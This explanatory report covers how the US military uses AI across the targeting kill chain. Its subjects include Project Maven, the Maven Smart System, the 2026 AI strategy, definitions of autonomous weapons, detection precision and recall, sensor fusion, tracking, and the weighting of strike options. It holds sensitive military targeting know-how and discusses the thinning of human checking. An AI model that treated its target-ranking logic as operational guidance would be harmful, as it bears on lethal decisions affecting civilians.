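# AI across the Military Kill Chain: From Assistant Tools to Enterprise-Wide Integration

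## What the kill chain is and what embedding AI across it means

The kill chain is the sequence of steps by which a military finds a possible target, decides whether to attack it, attacks it and judges the result. The US armed forces usually list the steps as find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The word "chain" fits because a failure at any step stops the attack. For example, a crew cannot hit a vehicle that nobody has located, however good its missiles are.

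The Pentagon first brought AI into the kill chain in 2017, when it began using image-recognition software to help analysts who could not keep up with drone video. Its ambitions have since grown. The US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, ordered work on AI "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" in its new AI strategy, and its leaders talk of embedding AI throughout the organisation. That could mean several different things, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of the steps in the kill chain.

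### Six steps and one suspected launcher

The case below is invented, but its steps follow the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the doctrine US forces use to choose and attack targets.

An enemy is firing ballistic missiles from trucks that come out of hiding, launch and drive off. Intelligence staff have marked a stretch of farmland as a likely hiding place, and a drone is filming it. The video shows a long vehicle beside a barn, its load under a tarpaulin. It might be a missile launcher or a truck carrying irrigation pipe.

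Finding here means little more than noticing something that deserves evaluation, which the Joint Chiefs call an emerging target. Nobody has yet established that the vehicle is a launcher. The staff can then pursue it at once, pass it to the planners who handle less urgent targets, keep watching it, discard it, or add it to the no-strike list of things that forces must not attack.

The staff do that in the fix step. They turn more sensors on the barn, perhaps a second drone with a better camera, and compare the results with other intelligence from the area. They need a positive identification, one based on observed characteristics of the target, and a position precise enough for the weapon. They also estimate how long the vehicle will stay exposed. If launchers usually leave within forty minutes, the remaining steps have to be finished in that time.

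Tracking keeps the vehicle under observation. If cloud covers the barn and the vehicle is gone when the cloud clears, the staff go back to fixing, and possibly to finding. Tracking continues until someone has determined the effect of the strike, so it runs alongside all the later steps.

The decision to attack is made in the step called "target", which involves the most tasks. Operations staff check that attacking this vehicle would serve the commander's objectives, that the law of war and the rules of engagement permit it, and that no list restricts it. They estimate the likely harm to the family in the farmhouse. They also make sure that no friendly aircraft or troops are in the way, work out which available weapons would have the desired effect, and present options to the responsible commander, who may approve one. The Joint Chiefs concede that this step can take a long time because it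 has so many requirements.

Engaging means sending the order to a crew, who must receive and understand it, and then carrying out the attack. Checks on the vehicle's identity continue before and during the attack, so a late sign, such as a farmer unloading pipe, can still stop the strike. Assessment begins with a quick look at whether the weapon hit and what it damaged. That look is normally not enough to recommend a second strike, although a confirmed miss may justify one. A fuller assessment of the damage, the weapon's performance and any harm to civilians comes later.

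Staff often run several of these steps at once, and a single aircraft with a good sensor and a missile may perform all six. The Joint Chiefs also observe that find, fix, track and assess mainly use sensors and analysts, while target and engage require staff time, forces and decisions. Software that recognises trucks in video therefore does not directly help the officer who has to choose a weapon, and finding targets faster may only lengthen the queue of targets awaiting that officer's decision.

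All six steps also fall within one phase of a longer process, the joint targeting cycle. Before the drone took off, the commander had set objectives and priorities, the staff had studied how the enemy's missile force works as a system, and planners had assigned aircraft and munitions. Those earlier choices determine which targets are worth finding and how much risk to civilians the commander will accept. In the 2026 strategy, "campaign planning" refers to this kind of earlier work.

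### Planned targets and targets that turn up

Deliberate targeting covers known targets that the staff plan to attack. They may schedule a strike for a particular hour, for example against a factory that makes launchers, or keep a target "on call", with the action planned and only the time left open. Dynamic targeting covers targets that come up during operations, usually within the current 24-hour period. These include a launcher that was already on the target list but not selected for attack that day, and the vehicle by the barn, which nobody had on record.

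Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ mainly in timing rather than the type of object, so the same launcher could be targeted either way. The two procedures also overlap. Staff plan on-call targets deliberately but normally strike them dynamically. The Joint Chiefs give mobile ballistic missiles as an example of targets "known but not located", for which much of the preparation can happen in advance. The same general standards of intelligence apply to both procedures, but in dynamic targeting staff may know the target in less detail when they attack, provided they know enough to meet the operational and legal requirements.

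Mark Odom, a retired Army brigadier general, reports in *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting* that Army divisions in a number of large command exercises set aside their deliberate plan on the day and struck dynamically, even though most targets are supposed to come from the deliberate process. The divisions also did not record damage separately for deliberate and dynamic targets, so they could not tell which process had produced the results. Such a division would find it equally hard to tell which process new software had improved.

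AI could affect both dynamic and deliberate targeting. Speed matters for dynamic targets because a vehicle, for example, may leave at any moment. For deliberate targets, *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests that AI gives the military a chance to reconsider the 72-hour cycle on which US forces have planned daily air sorties for decades.

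### Three changes under one word

Suppose software draws a box around a vehicle on an analyst's screen. The analyst checks it, agrees, and types the coordinates into the system the next officer uses. Here the AI is an assistant tool, because it helps one person with one task and that person passes on the result. AI is embedded in the workflow when the software saves the detection as a record with the picture, position and time attached. The next officer opens that record and the next program takes it as input, so nobody has to re-enter the data.

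Besides the connection between steps, the phrase "embedding AI *across* the kill chain" covers three separate things. Coverage is the number of steps that use AI. Sharing is the number of people and functions that work from the same system. Delegation is how much the system starts or decides by itself. A military can increase any one of them without changing the other two.

AI can be used at every step of the kill chain with next to no sharing or delegation. One brigade's targeting staff could have six separate programs to spot vehicles, compare them with known launchers, predict where they will drive, rank weapons, plot the missile's route, and compare pictures from before and after the strike. No other headquarters would use these programs, and each would run only when an officer pressed a button. The invented attack in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the civilian-harm monitoring group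 Airwars made with the AI Now Institute, is close to this example. AI is used from the first sensor data to the assessment after the strike, but people still confirm the identification and sign off the operation. Airwars describes today's military AI as a collection of overlapping algorithms without a single overarching programme.

Sharing can grow even when AI is used in only one step of the kill chain. The only AI might be a program that spots vehicles, but if its detections appear on a map shared by air planners, ammunition officers and a naval headquarters, hundreds of people would depend on that one model. Sharing can also extend to functions outside targeting. One of CSET's two case studies covers the resupply of ammunition to artillery units, which CSET argues AI could make faster and less labour-intensive while keeping human judgement in place. Enterprise-wide integration is the far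 end of this scale, where many commands use one shared set of data, software and models for logistics and budgeting as well as targeting.

Delegation can increase within a single step, even when the users stay the same. The program that spots vehicles could be allowed to turn the drone's camera back towards the barn without an analyst's approval. It would cover no more of the chain and serve the same three analysts, but it would start an action that one of them used to start. US doctrine appears to be moving in this direction. The Pentagon approved a revised targeting publication in April 2026 but has not released it. According to Bloomberg's account, relayed by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, a human operator initiates each action under existing procedures, whereas under the revision, AI would start some steps with a human supervising. A defence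 official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, because AI could start steps such as turning a camera without selecting or striking targets.

It is less clear that the three stay separate in a working headquarters. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, argue that AI which filters information and arranges the options already shapes what a commander can choose. If the ranking program offers four weapons for use against the launcher and never lists waiting as an option, the staff have delegated part of the decision, even though no rule has changed and an officer still approves every strike. Airwars goes further and claims that human oversight is steadily disappearing as militaries automate these tasks. That doesn't follow just from using AI in all six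 steps, since a military could in principle keep a careful, unhurried person at each. The argument also needs an empirical premise about how people behave when the software is fast and time is short.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

How much a military has delegated also determines which rules apply. A decision support system gathers and analyses information and may recommend actions, but a person formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when programmers wrote their decision trees by hand. Newer ones learn from data and can recognise objects, search intercepted messages, and generate and rank courses of action.

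The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon covers any system that can "select and engage targets" by itself after someone has switched it on. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) explains that the definition includes weapons an operator can override, so long as they need no more input to attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* adds that the US categories depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on technical sophistication. Even the most advanced language model is decision support if it recommends a strike on the launcher and an officer then orders it, while a fairly crude munition that circles over the farmland, picks out a launcher-shaped object and dives on it is an autonomous weapon.

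The definition comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. The directive covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and requires that they let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not obviously cover software that only advises. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, the retired Air Force general David Deptula makes the same distinction between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

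In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the Pentagon's directive should cover any agent that selects and engages targets, whether it sits in a munition or runs on a server. They point out that the Pentagon's definition depends on who selects and who engages, not on the system's physical form. Software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike would do both, even if the drones it directed were quite simple.

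This is a persuasive reading of the definition, but it applies to fewer existing systems than Bondar and Mande's language suggests. They write that such software will "soon" act without an operator, which implies that it generally does not yet. As long as an officer must approve the strike on the launcher, the software remains decision support under the current wording. If no approval were required, their argument would hold. Cases where an officer approves the strike but has had little chance to check it are harder to classify.

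The directive's wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tighter definitions over new ones, arguing that people already use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "agentic" interchangeably. The Pentagon is also setting up a separate Autonomous Warfare Command, for which an internal memo set near-term deadlines in December (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The organisational boundary could still blur, because Bondar and Mande hoped that such a command would also supply the software that directs the drones, which would put decision support and weapons under one owner.

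### From drone video to an "AI-first" force

Project Maven started at the low end of all three scales. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded it on 26 April 2017 with the memorandum *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). Breaking Defense (2017) reported that its first task was to sort video from surveillance drones, which was arriving faster than analysts could watch it. The team began with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and US forces were soon using its software against the Islamic State. The software looked for 38 classes of object. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the effort, told the Department of Defense's news service that an algorithm was about 75 lines of Python code inside a larger container of software and hardware. The software helped with finding and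 perhaps with tracking, and an analyst had to handle every result.

The next stage joined the steps together. The Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that grew out of the project, puts military data on one digital map and supports the work from detection to strike. An officer can see the suspected launcher, nearby aircraft and restrictions on the area in one place. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps was the early showcase, and CSET treats its results in fires (attacks with artillery, missiles and aircraft) as the standard for other functions to reach. By March 2026 every US combatant command was using the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg formally made it a program of record in a memo that month.

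Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had signed the AI strategy on 9 January, directing the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He writes that adding AI to existing workflows is not enough, and that the department should rebuild each workflow as it would have designed it had today's AI existed at the time. This is the most ambitious version of the shift that proponents claim. For the launcher, it would mean asking whether an image analyst, an intelligence officer and a weapons officer should still handle the vehicle one after another. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is the other main advocate. According to Annett and Giordano, he believes the department has used too little AI and now needs rapid, enterprise-wide integration.

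Hegseth and Michael, though, mostly use "embedding" to mean something milder: sharing AI tools with personnel. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Hegseth on "embedding generative AI into our daily battle rhythm", a headquarters' regular round of meetings and reports, in connection with an AI platform for office and field alike. In the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, Michael spoke of embedding leading models "into the workforce". The phrase about kill chain execution comes from the description of one of the seven projects.

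The strategy sorts those seven "pace-setting projects" into three groups.

| Group | Project | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Warfighting | Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology developers try out ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled systems |
| Warfighting | Agent Network | AI agents for battle management and decision support |
| Warfighting | Ender's Foundry | AI-enabled simulation, with quick feedback to developers and operators |
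| Intelligence | Open Arsenal | Faster conversion of technical intelligence into weapons |
| Intelligence | Project Grant | Deterrence through "dynamic pressure" in place of static postures |
| Enterprise | GenAI.mil | Leading commercial AI models for three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise | Enterprise Agents | A method for building and deploying AI agents in the department's everyday work |

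The vehicle by the barn falls under the warfighting group, where Agent Network covers the kind of tool that, as Tucker reported in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), should give commanders new target options almost at once. Open Arsenal might turn what intelligence officers learn from a captured launcher into a weapon against the next one. A clerk who asks a chatbot to draft a request for drone parts is using the enterprise group's product. "Enterprise" has two meanings here: one of the three groups and, in "enterprise-wide integration", the whole department. The groups also don't match the legal categories. Warfighting includes both Agent Network, which is explicitly about decision support, and Swarm Forge, which could well involve weapons that act on their own. Wood and colleagues argue that such debates should drop the general term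 "AI" and name the type of system, and this list illustrates why.

Each of the seven projects has a single leader, who reports progress monthly and had six months to arrange a first demonstration. The strategy also contains orders that apply beyond these projects. Every service and combatant command had to name at least three further projects within 30 days. Offices that refuse a request for data from the department's chief AI office must justify the refusal within a week. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Hegseth also asks for the newest commercial models within 30 days of their release, and for contracts that permit "any lawful use" of them. The contract terms led to a public dispute when Anthropic, an AI company, refused changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Arms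 Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Hegseth justifies the pace by arguing that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite behave as its users intend. His instructions on coverage and sharing are emphatic, but the public text has very little on delegation. It contains no rule about which steps of the kill chain an agent may start without a person's order, though there are also classified annexes.

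## How AI finds, identifies and tracks possible targets

The US military has used AI longest in the early steps of the kill chain, where it turns sensor data into possible targets for an officer to consider. Most of what the public knows about this concerns the Maven Smart System (MSS). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the computer-vision models that recognise objects belong to the wider Maven programme, while MSS displays their results. An error in identifying a vehicle could therefore start in the models or in MSS.

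The work divides roughly into six steps, though a real system may run them in a different order. For example, it may track an object with each sensor before matching the sensors' reports.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Light, radar echoes, radio signals, documents | Images, video and reports |
| Conversion | Files in many formats | Records that give time, place and type in the same way |
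| Detection | An image or a frame of video | Labelled boxes, each with a confidence score |
| Matching | Reports from several sensors | One record for one object |
| Tracking | Positions at successive moments | A path and a current position |
| Confirmation | The record and the imagery behind it | A candidate target, or a rejection |

### Collection and conversion

Sensors produce far more data than people can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images its satellites took in a single day. Targets also fill very little of each image. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's work on imagery in 2023, told The Cipher Brief that a target takes up about 0.02% of a picture from space. A traveller's face at an automated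 passport gate fills about 80% of the camera's view, a share some 4,000 times as large.

Cloud, a faulty sensor or a camera aimed at the next farm can keep the launcher out of the collected data, and software that analyzes the data later can't detect it.

Sensor data arrives in formats that the sensors' makers designed separately. According to CSIS, analysts used to consult several unconnected systems and carried printouts from one terminal to another. Cukor, Maven's first chief, recalled in March 2026 that people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Those percentages are probably more a figure of speech than a measurement, but the work he described explains why so much of MSS is built to bring data together. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its MSS in 2024. The number comes from the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson,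 who still gave it as the latest public figure in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. Industry sources told CSIS that it has since grown considerably. A data source can be drone video, radar, intercepted signals or a set of documents, so the total is a poor guide to how many cover any one location.

Conversion errors can be lethal. If one sensor's clock is 30 seconds off, a truck doing 60 kilometres an hour appears 500 metres from its true position. Coordinates can also be wrong. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson describes a 2001 strike in Afghanistan in which the battery died in a device US troops were using. When the device came back on, its coordinates had reset to its own location, and the missile hit the Americans who had called for it. No AI was involved, but the coordinates were in a valid format, so a program that checked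 only the format would have accepted them.

On the MSS map, yellow outlines mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other places on the no-strike list, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of reporting by Bloomberg. A yellow outline may come from a model that has just processed an image, but a school gets a blue outline only if somebody has entered it as a school, so it can be left unmarked if the record is outdated.

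### Detection

In GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*, Whitworth outlines how AI detects objects in images. People label the objects in a large number of images. Engineers then train a model on these labeled images, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. They then run new images through the model, a stage called inference, and it returns detections.

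Airwars explains that target recognition systems use convolutional neural networks. These networks pass small filters across an image. The early filters respond to edges, and later ones respond to combinations of edges that form shapes such as a wheel or a long cylinder. The last layers put a box around a promising area and label it. The label "launcher" means that the pixels resemble the launchers in the training images more than anything else in those images.

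Shelby Pierson, a former head of analysis at NGA, stresses in *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) that negative examples, images without the target, often matter as much as positive ones. If the training images contain launchers and empty fields but no trucks carrying irrigation pipe, the model has never had to tell a launcher from a pipe truck, and the vehicle by the barn will be hard to identify. Pierson adds that secrecy rules routinely keep developers from the images they need to retrain their models.

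The background can mislead a model as well. Maven's early models were trained largely on data from deserts, and they performed badly when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 because they hadn't been trained for snow or tanks. According to Manson, the team gathered new satellite images, trained the models on the column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and asked its contractors for better versions overnight. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a smaller case, in which soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Each such repair changes the model, so it has to be tested again.

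An enemy will also try to fool the software. Lawfare describes a test by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which eight Marines had to get past a system trained to recognise Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one posed as a fir tree, and the system missed them all. Software can as easily mistake a decoy for a real target. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that in the Army's first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in satellite imagery and a missile unit destroyed it. The decoy was good enough for an exercise, and the Army counts the strike as its soldiers' first on a target located by AI. In a war, an army relying on a detector that mistakes inflatable tanks for real ones would waste missiles on decoys.

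Change detection compares today's image with a baseline and marks the differences, such as new tyre tracks leading to a barn, rather than looking for a particular shape. It can reveal a launcher even if nobody has labelled examples of it, but the output shows only that something has changed. Airwars warns that such algorithms may struggle to tell a threat from ordinary variation. On a farm, for example, much changes at harvest time.

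### How often is a flag right?

Recall and precision describe a detector's errors. For a model that detects launchers, recall is the share of actual launchers that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

Suppose the sensors photograph 10,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers. The model flags 90 of the launchers, so its recall is 90%. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 objects, which makes 495 false alarms. Of its 585 flags, 90 are correct, so its precision is about 15%.

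False flags outnumber correct ones because launchers are rare, not because the model is particularly bad. A small error rate on everything else produces more flags than a high success rate on launchers. One could truthfully advertise the model as 95% accurate, because it classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate by the same measure.

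Precision therefore depends on where the military uses the model. If intelligence staff mark one stretch of farmland as a likely hiding place, and this narrows the search to 1,000 objects that still include all 100 launchers, the same model gives 90 true flags and 45 false ones. Two thirds of its flags are then right.

The other way to raise precision is to show only detections with higher confidence scores. A model gives each detection a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the operators choose the score above which a box appears on the screen. A stricter threshold might cut the launchers found from 90 to 70 and the false alarms from 495 to 99. Precision would rise to 41%, but the system would miss 20 more launchers. The better setting depends on whether a missed launcher or a false alarm does more harm, which the model can't determine.

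A confidence score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the detections it scores at 0.9 turn out to be true. An experimental Air Force program in 2021 was poorly calibrated. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program did well in ideal conditions, but after a subtle change to the sensor's angle and the number of missiles in view, it was right only about 25% of the time, with a stated confidence of 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson said "It was confidently wrong," a remark that Air Force Times repeats, and blamed the training data. The episode is five years old and concerned a prototype. But a confidence score comes from the same training as the label, so it can fail in the same unfamiliar conditions, which is when an officer would most want to rely on it. Pierson writes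 that doctrine on how to handle such scores in operations is still limited.

### What a second sensor adds

Whitworth, who has spent nearly 36 years in targeting, told The Cipher Brief that he wants a positive identification to rest on several overlapping sources. The invented example shows how much this can achieve if we add a radar that, like the camera, flags 90% of launchers and 5% of other objects, and whose mistakes are independent of the camera's.

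Before any flag, the odds that an object is a launcher are 1 to 99. A launcher has a 90% chance of being flagged and any other object has a 5% chance, so one flag multiplies the odds by 18, to 18 to 99, or a probability of about 15%. A second, independent flag multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 324 to 99, or about 77%.

| Rule for showing a target | Launchers found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
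| Camera alone | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Both agree, with independent errors | 81 | about 25 | 77% |
| Both agree, but half of the camera's false alarms also fool the radar | 81 | about 248 | 25% |
| Either one is enough | 99 | about 965 | 9% |

Combining sensors helps mainly when their errors are independent. A bundle of steel pipe on a long truck may look like a missile in both camera and radar images. Running a second model on the same photograph adds even less, because both models use the same image. A sensor that measures something different, such as engine heat or radio traffic, is more useful against an inflatable tank, although the enemy can imitate engine heat by putting a heater inside.

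The software also has to determine whether the two reports describe the same vehicle. It usually joins reports that are close enough in position, time and type. If the limits are too loose, it merges the launcher with a tractor 40 metres away and attributes the launcher's radio signals to the tractor. If they are too tight, it records one launcher as two. A subtler error occurs when two reports come from the same observation, for instance a drone image and an analyst's message about that image, and the software counts them as corroboration.

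CSIS says that MSS fuses all available sources in one interface, but does not explain the rule for joining two reports into one object. Showing a drone detection and an intercepted call at the same spot on a map does not establish that they belong together. If the interface only shows them together, the user still has to make the connection, perhaps without noticing that it is a judgement.

### Tracking over time

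Video is a series of still pictures, and a simple detector treats each one separately. Manson told Hendrix that the first Maven models worked this way in Somalia. They detected an object in some frames and missed it in others, so the marks on the screen flickered. They also picked up practically everything. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software.

A tracker links detections of a vehicle across video frames into a path. It predicts where the vehicle should be in the next frame from its last position and speed, looks for a detection near that point, and uses it to correct the estimate. If it finds none, it keeps predicting the vehicle's position for a while before ending the track. Staff can use the path to see, for example, that a vehicle now by a barn left a military depot at dawn.

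Long gaps in a track can make the system lose a target or confuse it with another. Manson reports that ocean spray on the lens of a small drone boat could occasionally stop an algorithm from following a ship. On land, two similar trucks may drive under a bridge together, and the tracker may swap them. Everything the staff knew about the first truck, including the depot, then attaches to the second. A long track is also weaker evidence of identity than it looks. If the model labels a vehicle a launcher in 300 frames, those labels are not independent confirmations, because whatever caused an error in the first frame is generally still present in the last.

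### The analyst's confirmation

An analyst then opens the imagery and accepts or rejects the label. CSIS writes that people remain responsible for this check and that MSS makes it quick and straightforward. The design of the mark also affects the check. The Maven team in Somalia had to choose between a box, which leaves the object visible, and a blob, which might cover a weapon on someone's shoulder.

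A careful analyst can remove many false alarms, but checking 585 flags at a minute each would take almost ten hours, and the launcher by the barn may leave within forty minutes. In practice, analysts can work much faster. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer wasn't necessarily careless, since the detections may have been obvious, but the account suggests that confirmation can involve very little checking.

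Analysts who only confirm the model's detections can also catch its false alarms but not its misses, so they would not see the ten launchers it failed to flag. Pierson recommends making automated detection the default and requiring staff to justify manual scanning. There is a good case for this when staff couldn't look at most of the imagery anyway, and people miss things too. During a live raid in Somalia, a Maven algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen. But under Pierson's arrangement, staff would find only what the model detects in most of the imagery, so it would help to know its recall, the share of real targets it detects.

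### The published accuracy figures

Few accuracy figures are public, and those are old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the first algorithm, which the team sent to the Middle East in December 2017, identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy after a week of combat trials. Kraus writes that early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different places and the Somalia figure means a precision below 50%, whereas the 80% could be almost any measure of accuracy.

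Bloomberg reported the best-known comparison of Maven with humans in 2024. According to Nordot's account of it, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven could do so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the same 84% and 60%, but for "objects" rather than tanks, and says the people were analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. Both accounts relay the same reporting, so they don't independently confirm the figures.

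The gap between 60% and 84% was large enough to justify the insistence on human checking at the time. Otherwise, the figures are less informative than their fame suggests, because neither account gives the number of false alarms. If the 60% is recall, then in the example with 10,000 objects, precision would be 11% if the system raised false alarms on 5% of the non-targets, but 86% if it did so on only 0.1%.

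The comparison is also out of date, because developers have repeatedly retrained the models since and computer vision has improved. There appears to be no later public measurement of Maven's detection accuracy in the field. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance" among the objectives Maven has helped with, but gives no numbers. Officials have instead published figures on speed and volume. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that latency, the delay in running inference, had improved by 80% in a year, and Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that analysts got through 40% more imagery in a year with the software's help. A detector with poor precision could still produce both gains. According to MeriTalk, NGA has also accredited two models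 against formal criteria, one of them Maven's, so the agency presumably has its own accuracy figures. Outsiders cannot tell whether Maven's accuracy has risen above 60% or whether it now matches a trained analyst's.

### From a recognised object to a lawful target

Even a perfect detector would leave open most of the question of whether an attack is lawful. Probasco lists identifying potential targets, locating them and "filtering down to the lawful valid targets" as separate tasks that soldiers practise in Scarlet Dragon. A model trained on images can help identify targets and partly help locate them. But whether forces may attack depends on facts that images often don't show, such as who is using the object, what for, and who is nearby.

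How much recognition helps the staff depends on the object. Correctly labeling a missile launcher helps a good deal because it is a weapon, although it may belong to a neutral country or have been captured by friendly troops. Pierson notes that an intelligence analyst often needs to know only that something is a tank, whereas for targeting the difference between two Russian-designed models, the T-72 and the T-90, has legal consequences and could affect escalation. Labeling a pickup truck helps almost not at all, because farmers and fighters drive the same ones. People are harder still to classify. Whitworth says that targeting requires telling combatants from non-combatants. That distinction depends more on status and conduct than on appearance.

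A target's surroundings can help identify it. People involved in planning for a war in the Pacific suggested to Manson that a fairly crude detector might be acceptable at sea. If civilian ships have had time to leave a defined area, whatever remains is probably hostile, and the algorithm only has to detect that something is there. The argument has some force, but the legal case for an attack then depends on the assumption that the area is clear of civilian ships, and somebody has to keep verifying that, as well as the position of friendly ships.

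A strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019 shows the distinction in practice. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, and most of their sensors were pointed at it. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but what else the commander knew or believed about it isn't public, because the military never released the results of a second review.

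## How AI proposes strike options and assesses results

An analyst who accepts a detection has, at best, identified the object. Officers still have to decide whether to attack it, choose a weapon, pass on the order and find out what the strike did. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the fullest public view of how MSS supports this work when he demonstrated the software at a Palantir conference on 12 March 2026.

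### From a click to a strike

In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, Stanley turns an object on the map into a detection with a "left click, right click, left click". The detection moves into a workflow, a fixed series of stages. The software then proposes courses of action, and the user works out which asset, such as an aircraft or an artillery battery, best suits the target.

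According to CSIS, the Pentagon's public demonstrations show a user comparing nearby assets by time to strike, distance and fuel. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the AI's proposals also cover the direction of attack and the munitions. The user selects an option, orders the strike and watches the result through drone or satellite feeds, all in the same program. Staff used to move each detection by hand through eight or nine systems.

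The table below shows roughly how the work would divide for the suspected launcher by the barn. The last column is partly inference, because the demonstrations show results on a screen but not the rules that produce them.

| Stage | What the person does | What the software has settled by then |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Accepts the vehicle and sends it into the workflow | Which objects carry a mark, and where they are |
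| Options | Opens the list of assets | Which assets count as available, and how long each would take |
| Comparison | Selects a course of action | The order of the list, the suggested munition and the direction of attack |
| Order | Orders the strike | The coordinates and other details in the order |
| Observation | Watches the feed and judges the result | Which images and reports appear beside the target |

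A person acts at every stage, but mostly on material the software has already sorted. For example, an officer comparing three assets doesn't normally see a fourth that the software left out because a database listed it as under repair.

The sequence Stanley described omits some of the work in the "target" step. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) explains that in US planning, a specialist called a weaponeer usually matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer informs the commander of the consequences of various strikes. Stanley's clicks covered the weaponeer's job but not the lawyer's, though that may only reflect what he chose to show. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the video was an "extended Palantir commercial" that did not show the platform's full scope, and that viewers wrongly concluded from it that AI was running the war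 in the Middle East. The demonstration is good evidence that MSS connects the steps, but it reveals little about how much checking happens between clicks.

### How the order of the list depends on the weights

Suppose three assets could hit the launcher, which will probably leave within forty minutes. The staff have estimated how likely each attack is to hurt someone in the farmhouse.

| Option | Delay | Chance of harming the family |
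|---|---|---|
| Rocket artillery | 6 minutes | 20% |
| Jet with a guided bomb | 14 minutes | 8% |
| Drone with a small missile | 34 minutes | 2% |

The faster options are also the riskier ones, so the software needs a rate of exchange between minutes and risk. Call it *k*, the number of minutes' delay that the commander would accept in order to lower the risk by one percentage point. A simple ranking program could then give each option a penalty:

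penalty = delay in minutes + *k* × risk in percentage points

The option with the lowest penalty appears first.

| *k* | Rockets | Jet | Drone | First on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 18 | 35 | Rockets |
| 2 | 46 | 30 | 38 | Jet |
| 5 | 106 | 54 | 44 | Drone |

Only *k* has changed; the delays and risks are the same. The rockets rank first when *k* is below about 0.67, the jet when it is between about 0.67 and 3.3, and the drone when it is above about 3.3. Someone has to choose *k*, possibly a commander who thought about this family, or a developer who needed a default value two years earlier.

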